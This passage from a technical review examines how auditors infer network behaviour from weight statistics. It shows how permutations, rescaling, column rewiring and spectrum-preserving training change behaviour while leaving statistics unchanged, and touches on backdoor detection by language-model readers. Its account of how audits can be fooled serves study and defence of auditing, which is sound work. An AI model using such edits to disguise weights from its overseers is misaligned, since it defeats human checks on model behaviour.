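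Rescaling also strengthens the case against treating the exponent as a measure of quality, because rescaling single units preserves the network's function exactly. The layer resets by Mason-Williams and colleagues preserved it only approximately. After they reset the third, fourth or fifth matrix, the network gave the same answer as before on 96–97% of test images.

Exponents may still be comparable among models that come straight from similar training runs, because training does not leave units at random scales. Weight decay, a common penalty on squared weights, favours the scale at which a unit's incoming and outgoing norms are equal. For A, both norms would be √3, or about 1.73. But an auditor who receives a file from someone with a reason to disguise it can't assume that training produced its scales.

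### Measures that ignore scale

The simplest fix is to multiply each unit's incoming norm, including any bias, by its outgoing norm. For A this gives 3 × 1 = 3 before the change and 6 × 0.5 = 3 after it, and the sorted list for all three units is 8, 3, 3 in both files. The products sum to 14, and twice that sum, 28, is the smallest total of squared weights that rescaling can produce. The original file's total is 34 + 6 = 40.

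This repair is not enough for deep networks. Rescaling a unit in the first hidden layer changes one incoming weight of every unit in the second, which changes those units' incoming norms. A path norm avoids the problem. To compute it, the auditor multiplies the absolute weights along each path from one input to one output, through one unit in each hidden layer, and adds up the products. Rescaling a unit multiplies its incoming weights by s and divides its outgoing weights by s, so the product along any path through it stays the same. In the example, the three paths with nonzero weights have products of 3, 8 and 3, so the path norm is 14.

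A large network has far too many paths to list, but an auditor can still compute the sum of the absolute values of their products. This takes one forward pass with every weight replaced by its absolute value, the biases set to zero and an input of all ones, followed by adding up the outputs. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) shows that if multiplying the weights and biases by positive factors leaves every path product unchanged, those factors must come from rescaling hidden units one by one. Path products therefore remove only the scale information that such rescaling changes.

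The same correction applies to measures that use data. A common way to rank units is by the variance of their activations, but *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) points out that rescaling can put units with nonzero variance in any order. It corrects for this by multiplying each unit's variance by the squared norm of its outgoing weights. Suppose each input in the running example is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The variances of A and B are 2.25 and 4, so B ranks higher. After A doubles, they are 9 and 4, so A ranks higher. The corrected values are 2.25 and 16 both before and after the doubling.

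An auditor who wants to keep all the information can normalise and then sort. Cha and colleagues divide each unit's incoming weights and bias by their joint norm and multiply its outgoing weights by the same number. This gives

A: ((1, 0), 0, 3), B: ((0, 1), 0, 8), C: ((0, 1), 0, −3).

Sorting the triples then gives C, B, A, with the outgoing weights breaking the tie between B and C. All six orders of the original file, and of any rescaled version, give this same list. The auditor can compute any statistic from it, but the energy of the new W₁ is useless because every unit now has an incoming norm of 1, and the information about size is now in the outgoing weights. For tanh and sine units, the auditor can also fix the sign, for example by making each unit's first nonzero incoming weight positive.

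For attention, the repair is to compute spectra of products. Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025), in *SELF*, use the singular values of W_Q W_Kᵀ and the eigenvalues of W_Qᵀ W_K to recognise copied models. If P reorders the residual stream and C changes the basis, the first product becomes

P W_Q C C⁻¹ W_Kᵀ Pᵀ = P (W_Q W_Kᵀ) Pᵀ,

which has the same singular values as before. The second becomes Cᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) (Cᵀ)⁻¹, and a change of this form never alters eigenvalues. In fact, apart from zeros, these are also the eigenvalues of W_Q W_Kᵀ. Eigenvalues were unsafe for a matrix between two hidden layers, whose rows and columns can move separately. They are safe for W_Q W_Kᵀ because its rows and columns both belong to the residual stream, which has a single order. For the value and output matrices, the corresponding product is W_V W_O.

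### Equivalent networks that rescaling cannot connect

Even a measure that ignores both order and scale can differ between two networks that behave identically. Zhao and colleagues cite a proof that reordering and rescaling account for all equivalent ReLU networks with one hidden layer, except in degenerate cases where two units switch on at the same boundary. The running example is one of these cases, since B and C both switch on at x₂ = 0. Together they contribute

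2 relu(4x₂) − relu(3x₂) = 5 relu(x₂).

Setting B's outgoing weight to 1.25 and C's to 0 therefore leaves the function unchanged. But the norm products go from (3, 8, 3) to (3, 5, 0), the path norm falls from 14 to 8, and the normalised and sorted list changes too.

The product W₂W₁ is still (3, 5), because the network's outputs alone determine it. Since relu(z) − relu(−z) = z, a network of this kind without hidden biases satisfies f(x) − f(−x) = W₂W₁x. The other measures depend partly on how a network is built, so two networks can differ in them and still behave the same.

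Deeper ReLU networks can have further hidden symmetries. For example, if a unit never switches on, its outgoing weights can take any value without changing the network's output. Tanh networks are simpler. Zhao and colleagues report that, under known conditions, reordering and sign flips connect all tanh networks that compute the same function.

### What rescaling does to weight readers

Cha and colleagues measured how much these symmetries affect weight readers. They used neural fields, small networks that store an image by computing a value for each position in it. In their first experiment, each of 480 ReLU networks had 32 hidden units and stored a circle, square, diamond, triangle, cross or ring. They trained readers to identify the stored shape, using 300 of the networks for training, 60 to choose settings and 120 for testing.

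They then reordered the hidden units of the test networks and rescaled each unit by a random power of two between 1/16 and 16. A computer can multiply and divide by powers of two without rounding, and the outputs changed by no more than 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. The table gives the percentage of shapes each reader named correctly. Guessing would give about 17%.

| What the reader used | Original | Reordered | Rescaled | Both |
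|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattened weights | 32.5 | 38.3 | 15.8 | 20.0 |
| Summary statistics | 96.7 | 96.7 | 21.7 | 24.2 |
| Summary statistics after normalisation | 97.5 | 97.5 | 97.5 | 97.5 |
| Set of units | 96.7 | 96.7 | 26.7 | 20.0 |
| Set of units after normalisation | 95.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Normalised, sorted and flattened weights | 71.7 | 71.7 | 71.7 | 71.7 |
| Outputs at 81 positions | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

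The statistics reader was a linear model that used 28 numbers. It took nine summary statistics, including the mean, standard deviation and three quantiles, for each of three groups (incoming weights, biases and outgoing weights), plus the output bias. None of the 28 numbers depends on neuron order, so reordering alone had no effect. When the neurons were also rescaled, accuracy fell from 96.7% to 24.2%. The reader got 87 shapes wrong that it had previously named correctly, and it corrected none of its earlier errors. Normalising the incoming weights before computing the statistics brought accuracy to 97.5%.

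The set reader also ignores order by design, because it averages its results over the units, but its accuracy fell to 20.0%. Cha and colleagues tried to fix this by training a set reader on randomly reordered and rescaled copies. This worked well for shapes, with 95.0% correct after both changes, but less well for 1,000 networks that stored handwritten digits. For the digits, accuracy fell from 66.0% to 55.5%, and the reader changed its answer for 38.0% of the images. Normalisation removed the problem completely and gave 69.0% accuracy.

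The table also shows that an invariant reader can be inaccurate. The reader of normalised, sorted and flattened weights always gave the same answer for equivalent files, but it identified only 71.7% of the shapes correctly. On digits its accuracy was 33.5%, compared with 74.0% for a reader of the networks' outputs. Even a reader that always answered "circle" would be invariant, so someone who tests a weight reader for an audit needs to report both its accuracy and how often its answers change between equivalent files.

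### Bias shifts in sine networks

Cha and colleagues ran a second experiment on sine networks that stored small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. HiddenProbe, a reader that uses hidden units' values before the sine as well as outputs, identified 30.0% of the objects correctly. Shifting the hidden biases by one period reduced its accuracy to 21.9% and changed its answer in 61.6% of cases. A shift of three periods reduced its accuracy to 14.2%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. The accuracy of a reader that used summary statistics of the weights and biases fell from 23.8% to 10.8% after a shift of one period.

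They found the cause by removing one dependence at a time. After they wrapped each hidden value into a single period, the shifts no longer affected HiddenProbe, and its accuracy was 29.3%. Sign flips still changed 19.1% of its answers, but overall accuracy fell by less than one percentage point because nearly as many answers became correct as became wrong. Replacing the hidden values with products that are the same for both signs removed this dependence too, and accuracy was then 28.7%.

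The effect was smaller when Cha and colleagues trained HiddenProbe with its developers' published settings on a much larger collection of networks and tested it on 10,000 images. A one-period shift lowered accuracy only from 57.8% to 57.6% but changed 7.3% of the answers. A three-period shift lowered accuracy to 54.4% and changed 22.0% of the answers. The accuracy of a reader that used only the networks' outputs stayed at 57.3% throughout. The size of the effect depends on the reader and its training, and most of the effect can be missed if only accuracy is measured.

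### Language models as readers

Language models can give different answers to the same question, which makes their sensitivity to these changes harder to measure. Cha and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the printed weights of 60 shape networks, three times in their original form and three times after reordering and rescaling. Its accuracy was 88.3% on the originals and 81.1% on the changed versions. However, two answers about the same original file disagreed 13.3% of the time, while an answer about the original and one about the changed version disagreed 15.7% of the time. GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy fell by a similar amount. For both models, the confidence interval for the drop excluded zero, but a test of whether the overall pattern of answers had changed was inconclusive (p = 0.16).

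In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) ran a smaller check with the same model. They used two tanh networks of 105 weights that predict deaths among simulated patients with a brain haemorrhage, each with a planted relationship for Astra to find. After they reordered the hidden units and flipped the signs of half of them, Astra found the same relationships at nearly the same strengths, 2.44 (previously 2.35) and 1.71 (previously 1.72). This is encouraging but limited evidence. There were only two networks, and neither change alters the size of any weight, which makes this an easier test than rescaling by factors of up to 16.

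## Different behaviour with identical statistics

Rescaling a unit changes a layer's statistics without changing the network's behaviour. The behaviour can also change while the statistics stay the same. In the running example, suppose someone swaps the outgoing weights of units 1 and 2 (A and B) but leaves all the incoming weights in place. W₂ changes from (1, 2, −1) to (2, 1, −1). At the input (1, 1), the contributions are now 6, 4 and −3, and the output falls from 8 to 7.

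No order-invariant statistic of a single layer can detect this. W₁ is unchanged, and W₂ contains the same three numbers as before, so its sum, quantiles, total energy (6) and only singular value (√6) are the same.

A cross-layer statistic can detect the swap because it uses the pairing of incoming and outgoing weights. The products of each neuron's incoming and outgoing norms, which rescaling does not affect, change from 3, 8, 3 to 6, 4, 3. But swapping A's outgoing weights with C's instead of B's leaves the products at 3, 8, 3, because A and C both have incoming norms of 3 and outgoing norms of 1. The output at (1, 0) changes from 3 to −3, while the output at (1, 1) stays at 8.

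### Permuting the columns of the last layer

Kumar and Najan state the general result for any network that ends in a linear layer,

f(x) = W φ(g(x)) + b.

Here g(x) is the list of weighted sums that reach the last hidden layer, φ is a function such as ReLU applied to each sum separately, and W has one column per hidden unit. Let P be a permutation matrix, and let f′(x) = WP φ(g(x)) + b be the network after permuting only the columns of W. The proposition has three parts.

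(a) Every order-invariant within-layer statistic is the same for both networks. The earlier layers and b have not changed. For the last layer, PPᵀ is the identity matrix, so

(WP)(WP)ᵀ = WPPᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ,

and this matrix determines the singular values and the total energy. Permuting columns also keeps every entry and every row norm, and only reorders the column norms. More generally, if a statistic satisfies s(WQ) = s(W) for every permutation Q, setting Q = P gives s(WP) = s(W).

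(b) Since φ acts on each number separately, Pφ(g(x)) = φ(Pg(x)). The edit therefore produces the same network as reordering only the hidden units' incoming weights and biases. A proper reordering would also move their outgoing weights to match.

(c) The two networks agree at an input x exactly when W(P − I)φ(g(x)) = 0, where I is the identity matrix. Subtracting one formula from the other proves this.

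Swapping A and B makes W(P − I) equal to (1, −1, 0), so the outputs agree exactly when relu(3x₁) = relu(4x₂). For example, both networks give 27 at (4, 3).

Part (a) does not cover cross-layer statistics, and the proposition does not guarantee that a permutation changes the function. Swapping the columns of two duplicate units, or of two units that never switch on, does not change it. Kumar and Najan therefore check that each permutation they use does. Anyone who has the original file can also easily see the edit, because the columns have moved. Kumar and Najan call the edit a "transparent counterfactual" and do not offer it as a way to hide anything.

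Even without the original file, an auditor may find traces of the edit. Kumar and Najan compared the original and edited versions of 24 small trained networks, and in 19 of them the units' incoming and outgoing norms agreed more closely in the original. In the running example, the correlation between the two lists of norms is 1 before A and B swap and −0.5 afterward. With five exceptions out of 24, this is not a dependable test, and it would miss a swap of A and C, which leaves the correlation at 1.

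### Training that never changes the spectrum

Training can change a network's behaviour without changing its spectrum, so no editing by hand is needed. *Reparameterized LLM Training via Orthogonal Equivalence Transformation* (Qiu, Buchholz and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that fills each weight matrix W₀ with random numbers, then trains two rotations, R and S, instead of the entries. The layer's weights are RW₀S. Rotations do not change singular values, so the trained matrix has the same spectrum as the random one, apart from slight approximation errors.

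A 1.3-billion-parameter language model trained this way had a perplexity of 13.70 on new text, compared with 14.73 for one trained with AdamW, the standard optimiser. In a smaller model, Qiu and colleagues set all the singular values to 1 at the start. This gave a perplexity of 27.29, the worst result of the four starting points they tried but close to the 26.68 of a conventionally trained model of the same size. An auditor who computed the spectra of those matrices would find almost nothing but ones. In *POET-X*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with a faster version of the method and got a perplexity of 12.05, compared with 12.69 for AdamW and 11.45 for Muon, a newer optimiser.

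Qiu, Buchholz and colleagues also used the method to fine-tune the language model BART-large to summarise news articles, and the summaries scored as well as those from ordinary fine-tuning. So someone can teach a model a new skill while leaving its singular values almost unchanged.

These results make it harder to infer from the spectrum what training has achieved. Holding the spectrum fixed lowered accuracy in the digit classifiers of Mason-Williams and colleagues, but these language models performed no worse with a fixed spectrum than with AdamW. An auditor who expects a heavy tail in every well-trained layer would mistake them for untrained models. However, fewer statistics are guaranteed to match here than in Kumar and Najan's proposition, because rotations can change unit energies and quantiles, which column permutations leave unchanged.

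### Does a weight reader compute or recognise?

Kumar and Najan designed their edit to test language models that predict a network's outputs from its weights. A model that predicts correctly might be calculating the outputs, or it might be recognising statistics that tend to accompany certain behaviour. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model to find backdoors in tiny transformers, and concluded that it detects a backdoor's statistical traces rather than its mechanism.

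Reordering the hidden units properly changes neither the statistics nor the correct answers, so it cannot distinguish the two explanations. *Same Fix, Different Weights* used such a reordering as a control and found it close to trivial for Claude, the model it tested. Permuting only the last layer's columns, which Kumar and Najan call rewiring, can distinguish them because it changes the correct answers but not the statistics. A reader that relies on the statistics must repeat its old answer, while one that computes the answer will give the new one.

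They first tried this on the 24 small networks, which sort inputs into three classes. The rewiring changed the predicted class on 10 to 16 of each network's 16 test inputs. They requested the model GPT-6.1 Sol and turned its tools off. It predicted every class correctly for the original, reordered and rewired networks, but only 29.2% of classes when they withheld the weights. It was also always right on networks of up to 4,099 parameters. Its output grew from about 690 tokens to about 14,400 as the networks got larger, as one would expect if it was doing the arithmetic step by step.

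Kumar and Najan nevertheless do not count this as evidence against recognition, because these networks contained nothing to recognise. Two predictors that used only layer statistics scored 29.4% and 25.8%, no better than guessing among three classes. A reader that passes on these networks might still use a shortcut on networks that have one.

They therefore set out conditions for an informative test. A shortcut must work on the original networks, meaning that a predictor given only the unchanged statistics beats a simple baseline by a margin fixed in advance. Proper reordering must reproduce the outputs, the statistics must match to numerical precision, and in most networks rewiring must change the property that the reader predicts. That change must be specific to the chosen rewiring, so that nobody could predict it from another random swap. Finally, it must be possible to confirm which model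 gave the answers. GPT-6.1 Sol failed this last condition because the interface did not report which model had run, and a request for GPT-6 Astra returned identical final answers to every prompt.

| Networks and prediction target | Shortcut works | Edit is sound | Change is specific | Reader confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small networks, GPT-6.1 Sol | no | yes | yes | no |
| Small networks, Qwen3.8-27B | no | yes | yes | yes |
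| Digit classifiers, accuracy | no | yes | not tested | no reader run |
| Photo classifiers, accuracy | only for familiar designs | yes | no | no reader run |
| Photo classifiers, class of each image | no | yes | yes | no reader run |
| Networks with a planted rule | yes | yes | yes | yes |

### Why no natural setting qualified

Kumar and Najan ran an open-weight model, Qwen3.8-27B, on their own hardware, which solved the problem of identity but not the problem of the missing shortcut. The results again gave no evidence that the model could do the task. Without reasoning, it scored 29.7% with the weights and 29.2% without them. With reasoning, it reached the 8,192-token limit before finishing in 71 of 72 trials, which Kumar and Najan attribute to having set the limit too low.

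They then looked for a natural shortcut in 60 published classifiers of handwritten digits and 60 of CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). Weight statistics predicted the accuracy of the photo classifiers, but only for networks with the same kinds of nonlinear function as those in the training set. Rewiring changed accuracy by at least half a percentage point in 49 of the 60. But the accuracy after swapping two random columns closely predicted the rewired network's accuracy, with a correlation of 0.975. A reader could therefore give the right answer by estimating the effect of a typical swap, without working out the effect of the actual one.

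Predicting each image's class removed that problem. In the typical photo classifier, a random swap reproduced only 13.8% of the predictions that rewiring had changed. But the shortcut no longer worked. Kumar and Najan wrote two rules that used the hidden units' values, the output biases, and the last layer's weights without their column order. The rules agreed with the network on 22.0% and 21.5% of images, worse than always naming the network's most frequent class (22.9%). Kumar and Najan also prepared a test of Qwen3.8-27B on this task but did not run it.

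The two failures have the same cause. Accuracy is an average over thousands of images, so different rewirings can lower it by much the same amount. The class of a single image depends on which unit feeds which output, and within-layer statistics leave out that pairing. A shortcut for single images needs other information about the pairing. Kumar and Najan tried only two simple rules, so a better one may exist for these networks.

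### Networks with a planted rule

Kumar and Najan next built networks in which a hidden unit's incoming weights reveal which outgoing weights they are paired with. Each unit votes for one of the three classes, the first, second or third, according to which of its first three incoming weights is largest. For example, a unit with incoming weights 0.2, 1.5, −0.3 and 0.8 votes for the second class. Each unit's outgoing weight to the class it votes for is between 1 and 2, plus a little noise, and its other outgoing weights are close to zero.

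A simple program can therefore predict classes accurately without matching the columns of the last layer to their units. It works out each unit's value and preferred class from the incoming weights, adds up the values for each class, multiplies the totals by an average outgoing weight, and adds the output biases. On three sets of 24 networks, it predicted 93.8%, 94.8% and 93.5% of classes correctly, compared with between 51% and 60% for always choosing the most common class.

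The rewiring swaps the columns of two units that favour different classes. The program cannot detect this swap, so its predictions stay the same. On the second set of networks, it correctly predicted the rewired network's class for only 5.7% of the inputs whose class had changed. A program that ran the network predicted all of them correctly. On the original networks, the two programs had performed similarly, scoring 94.8% and 100% respectively.

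Kumar and Najan did not test a language model on the first set of networks, because the shortcut program missed a threshold they had set in advance. The threshold turned out to require about 95% accuracy from that program instead of a clear separation between the two programs. They replaced the threshold and drew new networks rather than relaxing it after seeing the results.

On the second set, Qwen3.8-27B could reason for up to 32,768 tokens. It gave the rewired network's class for 90.6% of the changed inputs and the original class for 1.0%. Kumar and Najan then publicly registered their hypotheses and repeated the experiment on 24 fresh networks. Qwen3.8-27B gave the rewired network's class for 87.5% of the changed inputs and never gave the original class. Three of its 72 answers were unreadable, which may account for most of the remaining 12.5%. A second open-weight model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B,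 gave the rewired network's class for 77.1% and the original class for 4.2%. For both models, the confidence interval for the difference between these rates lay well above zero. A third model, gpt-oss-20b, reached the token limit in 51 of 72 trials, so its result is uninformative.

Without reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B predicted 41.7% of the original networks' classes correctly both with and without the weights. It appeared not to use the weights, and it had not fallen back on the shortcut.

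Two language models followed the rewired networks, even though an available shortcut would have been right about 94% of the time on the originals. This is good evidence about networks with eight hidden units, but weaker evidence about the networks an auditor is likely to receive. Qwen3.8-27B used about 25,000 tokens for each eight-unit network, and a reader that cannot compute every step of a larger one has more reason to rely on statistics. Kumar and Najan have not yet found a language model that does this, and their test has detected it only in a program they wrote for the purpose.

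### Shuffled weights and reordered labels

A cruder edit shuffles the values within each array. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, did this to all 22 arrays of a CIFAR-10 classifier with about 125,000 parameters. Each array's mean, quantiles and total energy stayed the same, but the classifier's accuracy fell from 82.36% to 7.78%, slightly below the 10% expected from guessing. Unlike permuting columns, this kind of shuffle usually changes the singular values, so an auditor who compared spectra would probably have noticed it.

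Ahmed gave the weights to Claude Opus 5.5 as plain text, without tools, and asked which dataset the network had learned from. Claude answered CIFAR-10 with 90% confidence for the original network and 45% for the shuffled one. For the shuffled network, it correctly reported that the last layer lacked a pattern separating vehicles from animals, and acknowledged that its guess relied partly on how common the dataset is. But it did not detect the shuffling, and it still claimed that the weights indicated colour photographs. Its evidence was a gap between colour channels that appeared in 3 of 16 filters before the shuffle and 2 of 16 after it.

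The drop in confidence suggests that the model had used some real structure in the original weights. Ahmed considers the control fairly weak, since a shuffle destroys the structure that any reader would need, and ran it only once. A more telling test moved the vehicle classes to different output positions. This reorders the last layer's rows and biases, so it also preserves that layer's energies and spectrum. Once Ahmed renumbered the labels to match, the network was as accurate as before. The model found the group of vehicle outputs in its new place but treated the outputs as if they followed the standard CIFAR-10 order. All nine pairs of classes it interpreted were wrong; for example, it read the outputs for automobile and truck as deer and horse.

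Herrmann and colleagues had shown the same weakness in 2024 in programs trained to read weights. They tested these readers on LSTMs, recurrent networks that process a sequence one step at a time and feed their hidden units' values back into themselves. Each LSTM layer has four gates with separate weights, so a proper reordering has to move the matching rows, columns and biases of all four together. The researchers compared proper reorderings with incomplete ones that changed what the network did. The reader that used summary statistics of each array gave the same result for both, while a reader that used flattened weights changed its result for both. Only a reader designed around the symmetry, and readers that ran the network on test sequences, kept the same result for proper reorderings and changed it for incomplete ones.

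Herrmann and colleagues also trained a second network to imitate each LSTM from a reader's 16-number description of it. Of the six methods they compared, descriptions based on array statistics, which lose information, led to the worst imitations of LSTMs that generated strings in artificial languages.

### What a comparison of statistics can prove

The table applies five changes to the running example.

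| Change | Energies and spectra | Norm products | W₂W₁ | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List the units as C, A, B | same | 3, 8, 3 | 3, 5 | same |
| Double A's incoming weights, halve its outgoing weight | changed | 3, 8, 3 | 3, 5 | same |
| Swap the outgoing weights of A and B | same | 6, 4, 3 | 6, 1 | different |
| Swap the outgoing weights of A and C | same | 3, 8, 3 | −3, 11 | different |
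| Reverse the sign of A's incoming and outgoing weights | same | 3, 8, 3 | 3, 5 | different |

Reordering neurons cannot change an order-invariant statistic, so a difference beyond rounding error proves that the weights themselves have changed. The behaviour may still be the same, as the doubling of A shows. The networks in the last three rows have matching energies and spectra but compute different functions, so matching statistics do not prove that either the weights or the behaviour are unchanged.

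In this example, a change in W₂W₁ does prove that the behaviour has changed, because the outputs determine that product. As before, the behaviour can also change while the product stays the same. In the last row, A's contribution becomes −relu(−3x₁), so the output at (1, 0) goes from 3 to 0, but all three measures stay the same. The sum of the entries of W₁ changes under this edit but not under either swap.

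An auditor can prove from the weights that two networks with one hidden layer behave identically by showing that their full collections of triples match once differences of scale are removed.

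## What weight statistics reveal about accuracy and planted faults

An edit can change a network's behaviour without changing any layer's statistics, but ordinary training does not make such edits. Among networks left unedited after training, statistics and behaviour may correlate closely enough for an auditor to predict behaviour from the statistics.

### Predicting accuracy from layer statistics

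Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, tested this on about 120,000 small image classifiers, roughly 30,000 for each of four datasets: handwritten digits, clothing, house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs, the last two in greyscale. Every network had the same design, with 4,970 weights and biases, but its own randomly chosen settings, including the optimiser, the learning rate, the starting weights and the activation function (the nonlinear function each unit applies).

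They then described each network with 56 numbers: the mean, variance, minimum, maximum and three quartiles, computed separately for the weights and biases of each of the four layers. None of these numbers depends on the order of the units. They trained an ensemble of decision trees on half of the networks and used it to predict the test accuracy of the other half. The table gives its R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

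| What the predictor used | Digits | Clothing | Photographs | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics of each layer (56 numbers) | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| All weights and biases in file order | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.970 | 0.971 |
| Norms of each layer's weights and biases (8 numbers) | 0.981 | 0.983 | 0.960 | 0.971 |
| Statistics of the whole network (7 numbers) | 0.953 | 0.955 | 0.914 | 0.908 |
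| The training recipe | 0.918 | 0.924 | 0.934 | 0.935 |

The layer statistics did better than the full list of weights, although anyone with the list can compute the statistics. Unterthiner and colleagues suggest that their predictors could not learn to sort thousands of numbers, as finding a quartile requires. The eight norms, which are square roots of energies, did almost as well as the full list.

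These scores are high partly because the networks differed so much. Many had learned nothing, and on three of the datasets the distribution of accuracies had a peak at about 10%, the level expected from guessing. Among the photograph classifiers trained with the optimisers Adam or RMSProp, the largest bias in the last layer was below 0.1 in every network that performed near chance and above 0.1 in every other network. All biases had started at zero. Telling whether a network has learned anything is much easier than telling a good network from a slightly better one, and an R² computed over all the networks does not show how well the predictor does the harder task.

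A predictor trained on one dataset could also rank networks trained on another, with a Kendall's tau between 0.60 and 0.80. Tau measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 to 1, so the predictor put between 80% and 90% of pairs in the right order. Its predicted accuracies could be far off, because a good digit classifier is right much more often than a good photograph classifier. On 216 larger networks of a different design, tau fell to between 0.28 and 0.59, depending on the networks' width. Ranking those networks by their training accuracy gave a tau between 0.64 and 0.83.

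### Recognising the recipe

A predictor can predict a network's accuracy well without measuring the network's quality. It could use the statistics to identify which training recipe produced the network, then output the accuracy that networks from that recipe usually reach.

In *Classifying the Classifier* (2020), Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues trained 16,000 image classifiers with different settings and tried to recover those settings from the weights. Using statistics of each layer, a simple linear classifier could identify the dataset, the optimiser and the activation function almost as well as a deep network given the weights themselves. Most of the information about the optimiser was in the biases of the convolutional layers. They also measured how each setting affected accuracy, excluding networks that had failed to learn. On average, the method of choosing the starting weights had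 the largest effect, followed by the activation function and the optimiser.

The running example shows how this can mislead an auditor. Suppose networks from one training program usually have a first-layer energy near 34 and an accuracy near 95%, and networks from another usually have an energy near 61 and an accuracy near 80%. A predictor that has learned this pattern would predict an accuracy of about 95% for the example, whose energy is 34. If someone doubles unit A's incoming weights and halves its outgoing weight, the energy rises to 61 and the predicted accuracy falls to 80%, but every output stays the same.

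The results of Unterthiner and colleagues suggest that recipes are only part of the explanation. On the photograph classifiers, the recipe left 6.6% of the variation in accuracy unexplained, while the layer statistics left 1.6%. The statistics may capture how an individual training run turned out, or their link to accuracy may simply be easier to learn than the recipe's. The rankings across datasets do not settle the question, because Unterthiner and colleagues drew recipes for all four datasets from the same ranges, and a recipe that fails on photographs will often fail on digits too.

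Kumar and Najan tested the recipe explanation more directly during their search for a natural shortcut. They used 60 CIFAR-10 classifiers and 60 digit classifiers, with each set divided into four families by activation function: GELU, ReLU, sigmoid and tanh. They predicted accuracy with a linear regression on each layer's norms, quantiles and singular values. They fitted the regression either on other networks from all four families or only on networks from outside the family being tested. The table gives the average error, where 0.01 is one percentage point of accuracy.

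| Prediction | CIFAR-10, known families | CIFAR-10, new family | Digits, known families | Digits, new family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From weight statistics | 0.0748 | 0.194 | 0.0159 | 0.0215 |
| Always the training average | 0.1218 | 0.153 | 0.0132 | 0.0157 |
| The family's average | 0.0861 | – | 0.0116 | – |

With known families, the weight statistics reduced the error on CIFAR-10 from 0.1218 to 0.0748. Knowing only the activation function, without looking at the weights, would have reduced it to 0.0861, about three quarters of the improvement. The remaining quarter is some evidence that the statistics reflect more than the family, but it isn't strong, because the error varied across 20 random divisions of the networks and reached the same 0.0861 in the worst one.

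When the regression had not seen a model family before, its predictions of accuracy from the weight statistics were worse than predicting a constant, so an auditor would have been better off ignoring the weights. One likely reason is that the regression had learned which statistics go with which family, and so predicted the wrong accuracy from a new family's statistics.

On the digit classifiers, the statistics predicted accuracy less well than a constant did, even with known families. These networks' accuracies varied so little that always predicting the average was off by only 1.3 percentage points, which left little room for improvement. Sixty networks are also very few compared with the 15,000 that Unterthiner and colleagues used for training on each dataset, so a larger collection might give a better result.

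### Benchmark scores of 499 language models

Zhang and colleagues applied the same idea to 499 open language models with 19 million to 70 billion parameters, mostly from the Llama, Mistral, GPT and Pythia families. For each of seven weight matrices in every transformer block, they computed the power-law exponent, which describes how slowly the largest squared singular values fall off. To compare two models, they ranked each model's layers by exponent, separately for each type of matrix, and measured how well the rankings agreed. They averaged this agreement over the seven types to get the models' similarity, and defined distance as 1 minus similarity.

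Each model's predicted benchmark score was the average score of the three most similar models with known scores, with closer models given more weight. Each weight was one divided by the distance. For example, if the three models are at distances of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04 and have scores of 60, 62 and 50, their weights are 100, 50 and 25, and the predicted score is 59.1.

They randomly split the models into 249 with known scores and 250 with scores to predict, and repeated this 100 times. The table compares the average errors, in points, with those of two methods that run each model on sample text and use its internal activations.

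| Benchmark | Exponents | EmbedLLM | LLMDNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (reasoning) | 2.27 | 1.61 | 7.12 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 3.25 | 3.50 | 11.65 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 1.95 | 3.14 | 6.78 |
| TruthfulQA (factual accuracy) | 2.99 | 1.96 | 3.43 |

An average error of 1.95 on MMLU is small, given that the models scored between 23 and 71. The method also needs no test questions and is fast, taking 337 seconds for Llama-2-7B, compared with 2,633 for EmbedLLM and 5,393 for LLMDNA. But the accuracy comparison is not entirely fair, because the other two methods predicted scores with a linear regression instead of looking up similar models. LLMDNA might have been much more accurate with the same lookup.

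Related models could explain much of the result. Developers make many open models by training an existing one a little further, and these relatives often have similar scores. A random split puts relatives on both sides, and the same exponents can be used to identify a model's family very accurately. The three most similar models will therefore often be relatives of the model in question, and the method may do little more than copy a relative's score, which an auditor could do by reading the model's documentation.

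Unterthiner and colleagues had warned about this kind of leakage in 2020. They used each recipe only once so that near-copies could not end up in both halves of their data. An earlier collection by other researchers contained three networks for each recipe, differing only in the random seed. The gap between training and test accuracy varied about a hundred times less among networks that shared a recipe than across the whole collection.

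Zhang and colleagues did not report how well a family's average score would have predicted their benchmarks, or what happens when a whole family is missing from the models with known scores. They did test predictions within two families, Llama-13b and Llama-2-13b, using models that scored more than five points above their base model, so copying the base model's score would have been off by more than five points. In the Llama-13b family, the average errors were 1.55 points on MMLU and 1.94 on TruthfulQA. The predicted rankings agreed with the true ones better than chance in seven of eight tests. The exception was MMLU in the Llama-2-13b family (p = 0.83).

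So the method does more than identify the base model, but it could still be copying closer relatives, such as another model trained from the same improved version. Leaving out entire families would show whether exponents are informative about a model with no known relatives, which is when an auditor would most need them. The CIFAR-10 results give some reason to expect a much larger error in that test.

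### Two statistics for faults in clinical networks

Even a perfect prediction of accuracy would not reveal a rare fault, because accuracy is an average over many cases. Finding a fault requires a statistic that responds to that specific fault. Nusrat and Nusrat tried two such statistics on their networks for screening radiotherapy requests.

The networks have two hidden layers and should send a request to a physicist if it breaks any of four rules:

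- The dose requested for the tumour is above the maximum dose allowed there.
- Too much of the jawbone lies inside the tumour target, and the jawbone's dose limit is below the tumour dose.
- The dose limit for the spinal cord is below the lowest dose achievable.
- The request names a structure that is missing from the patient's scan data.

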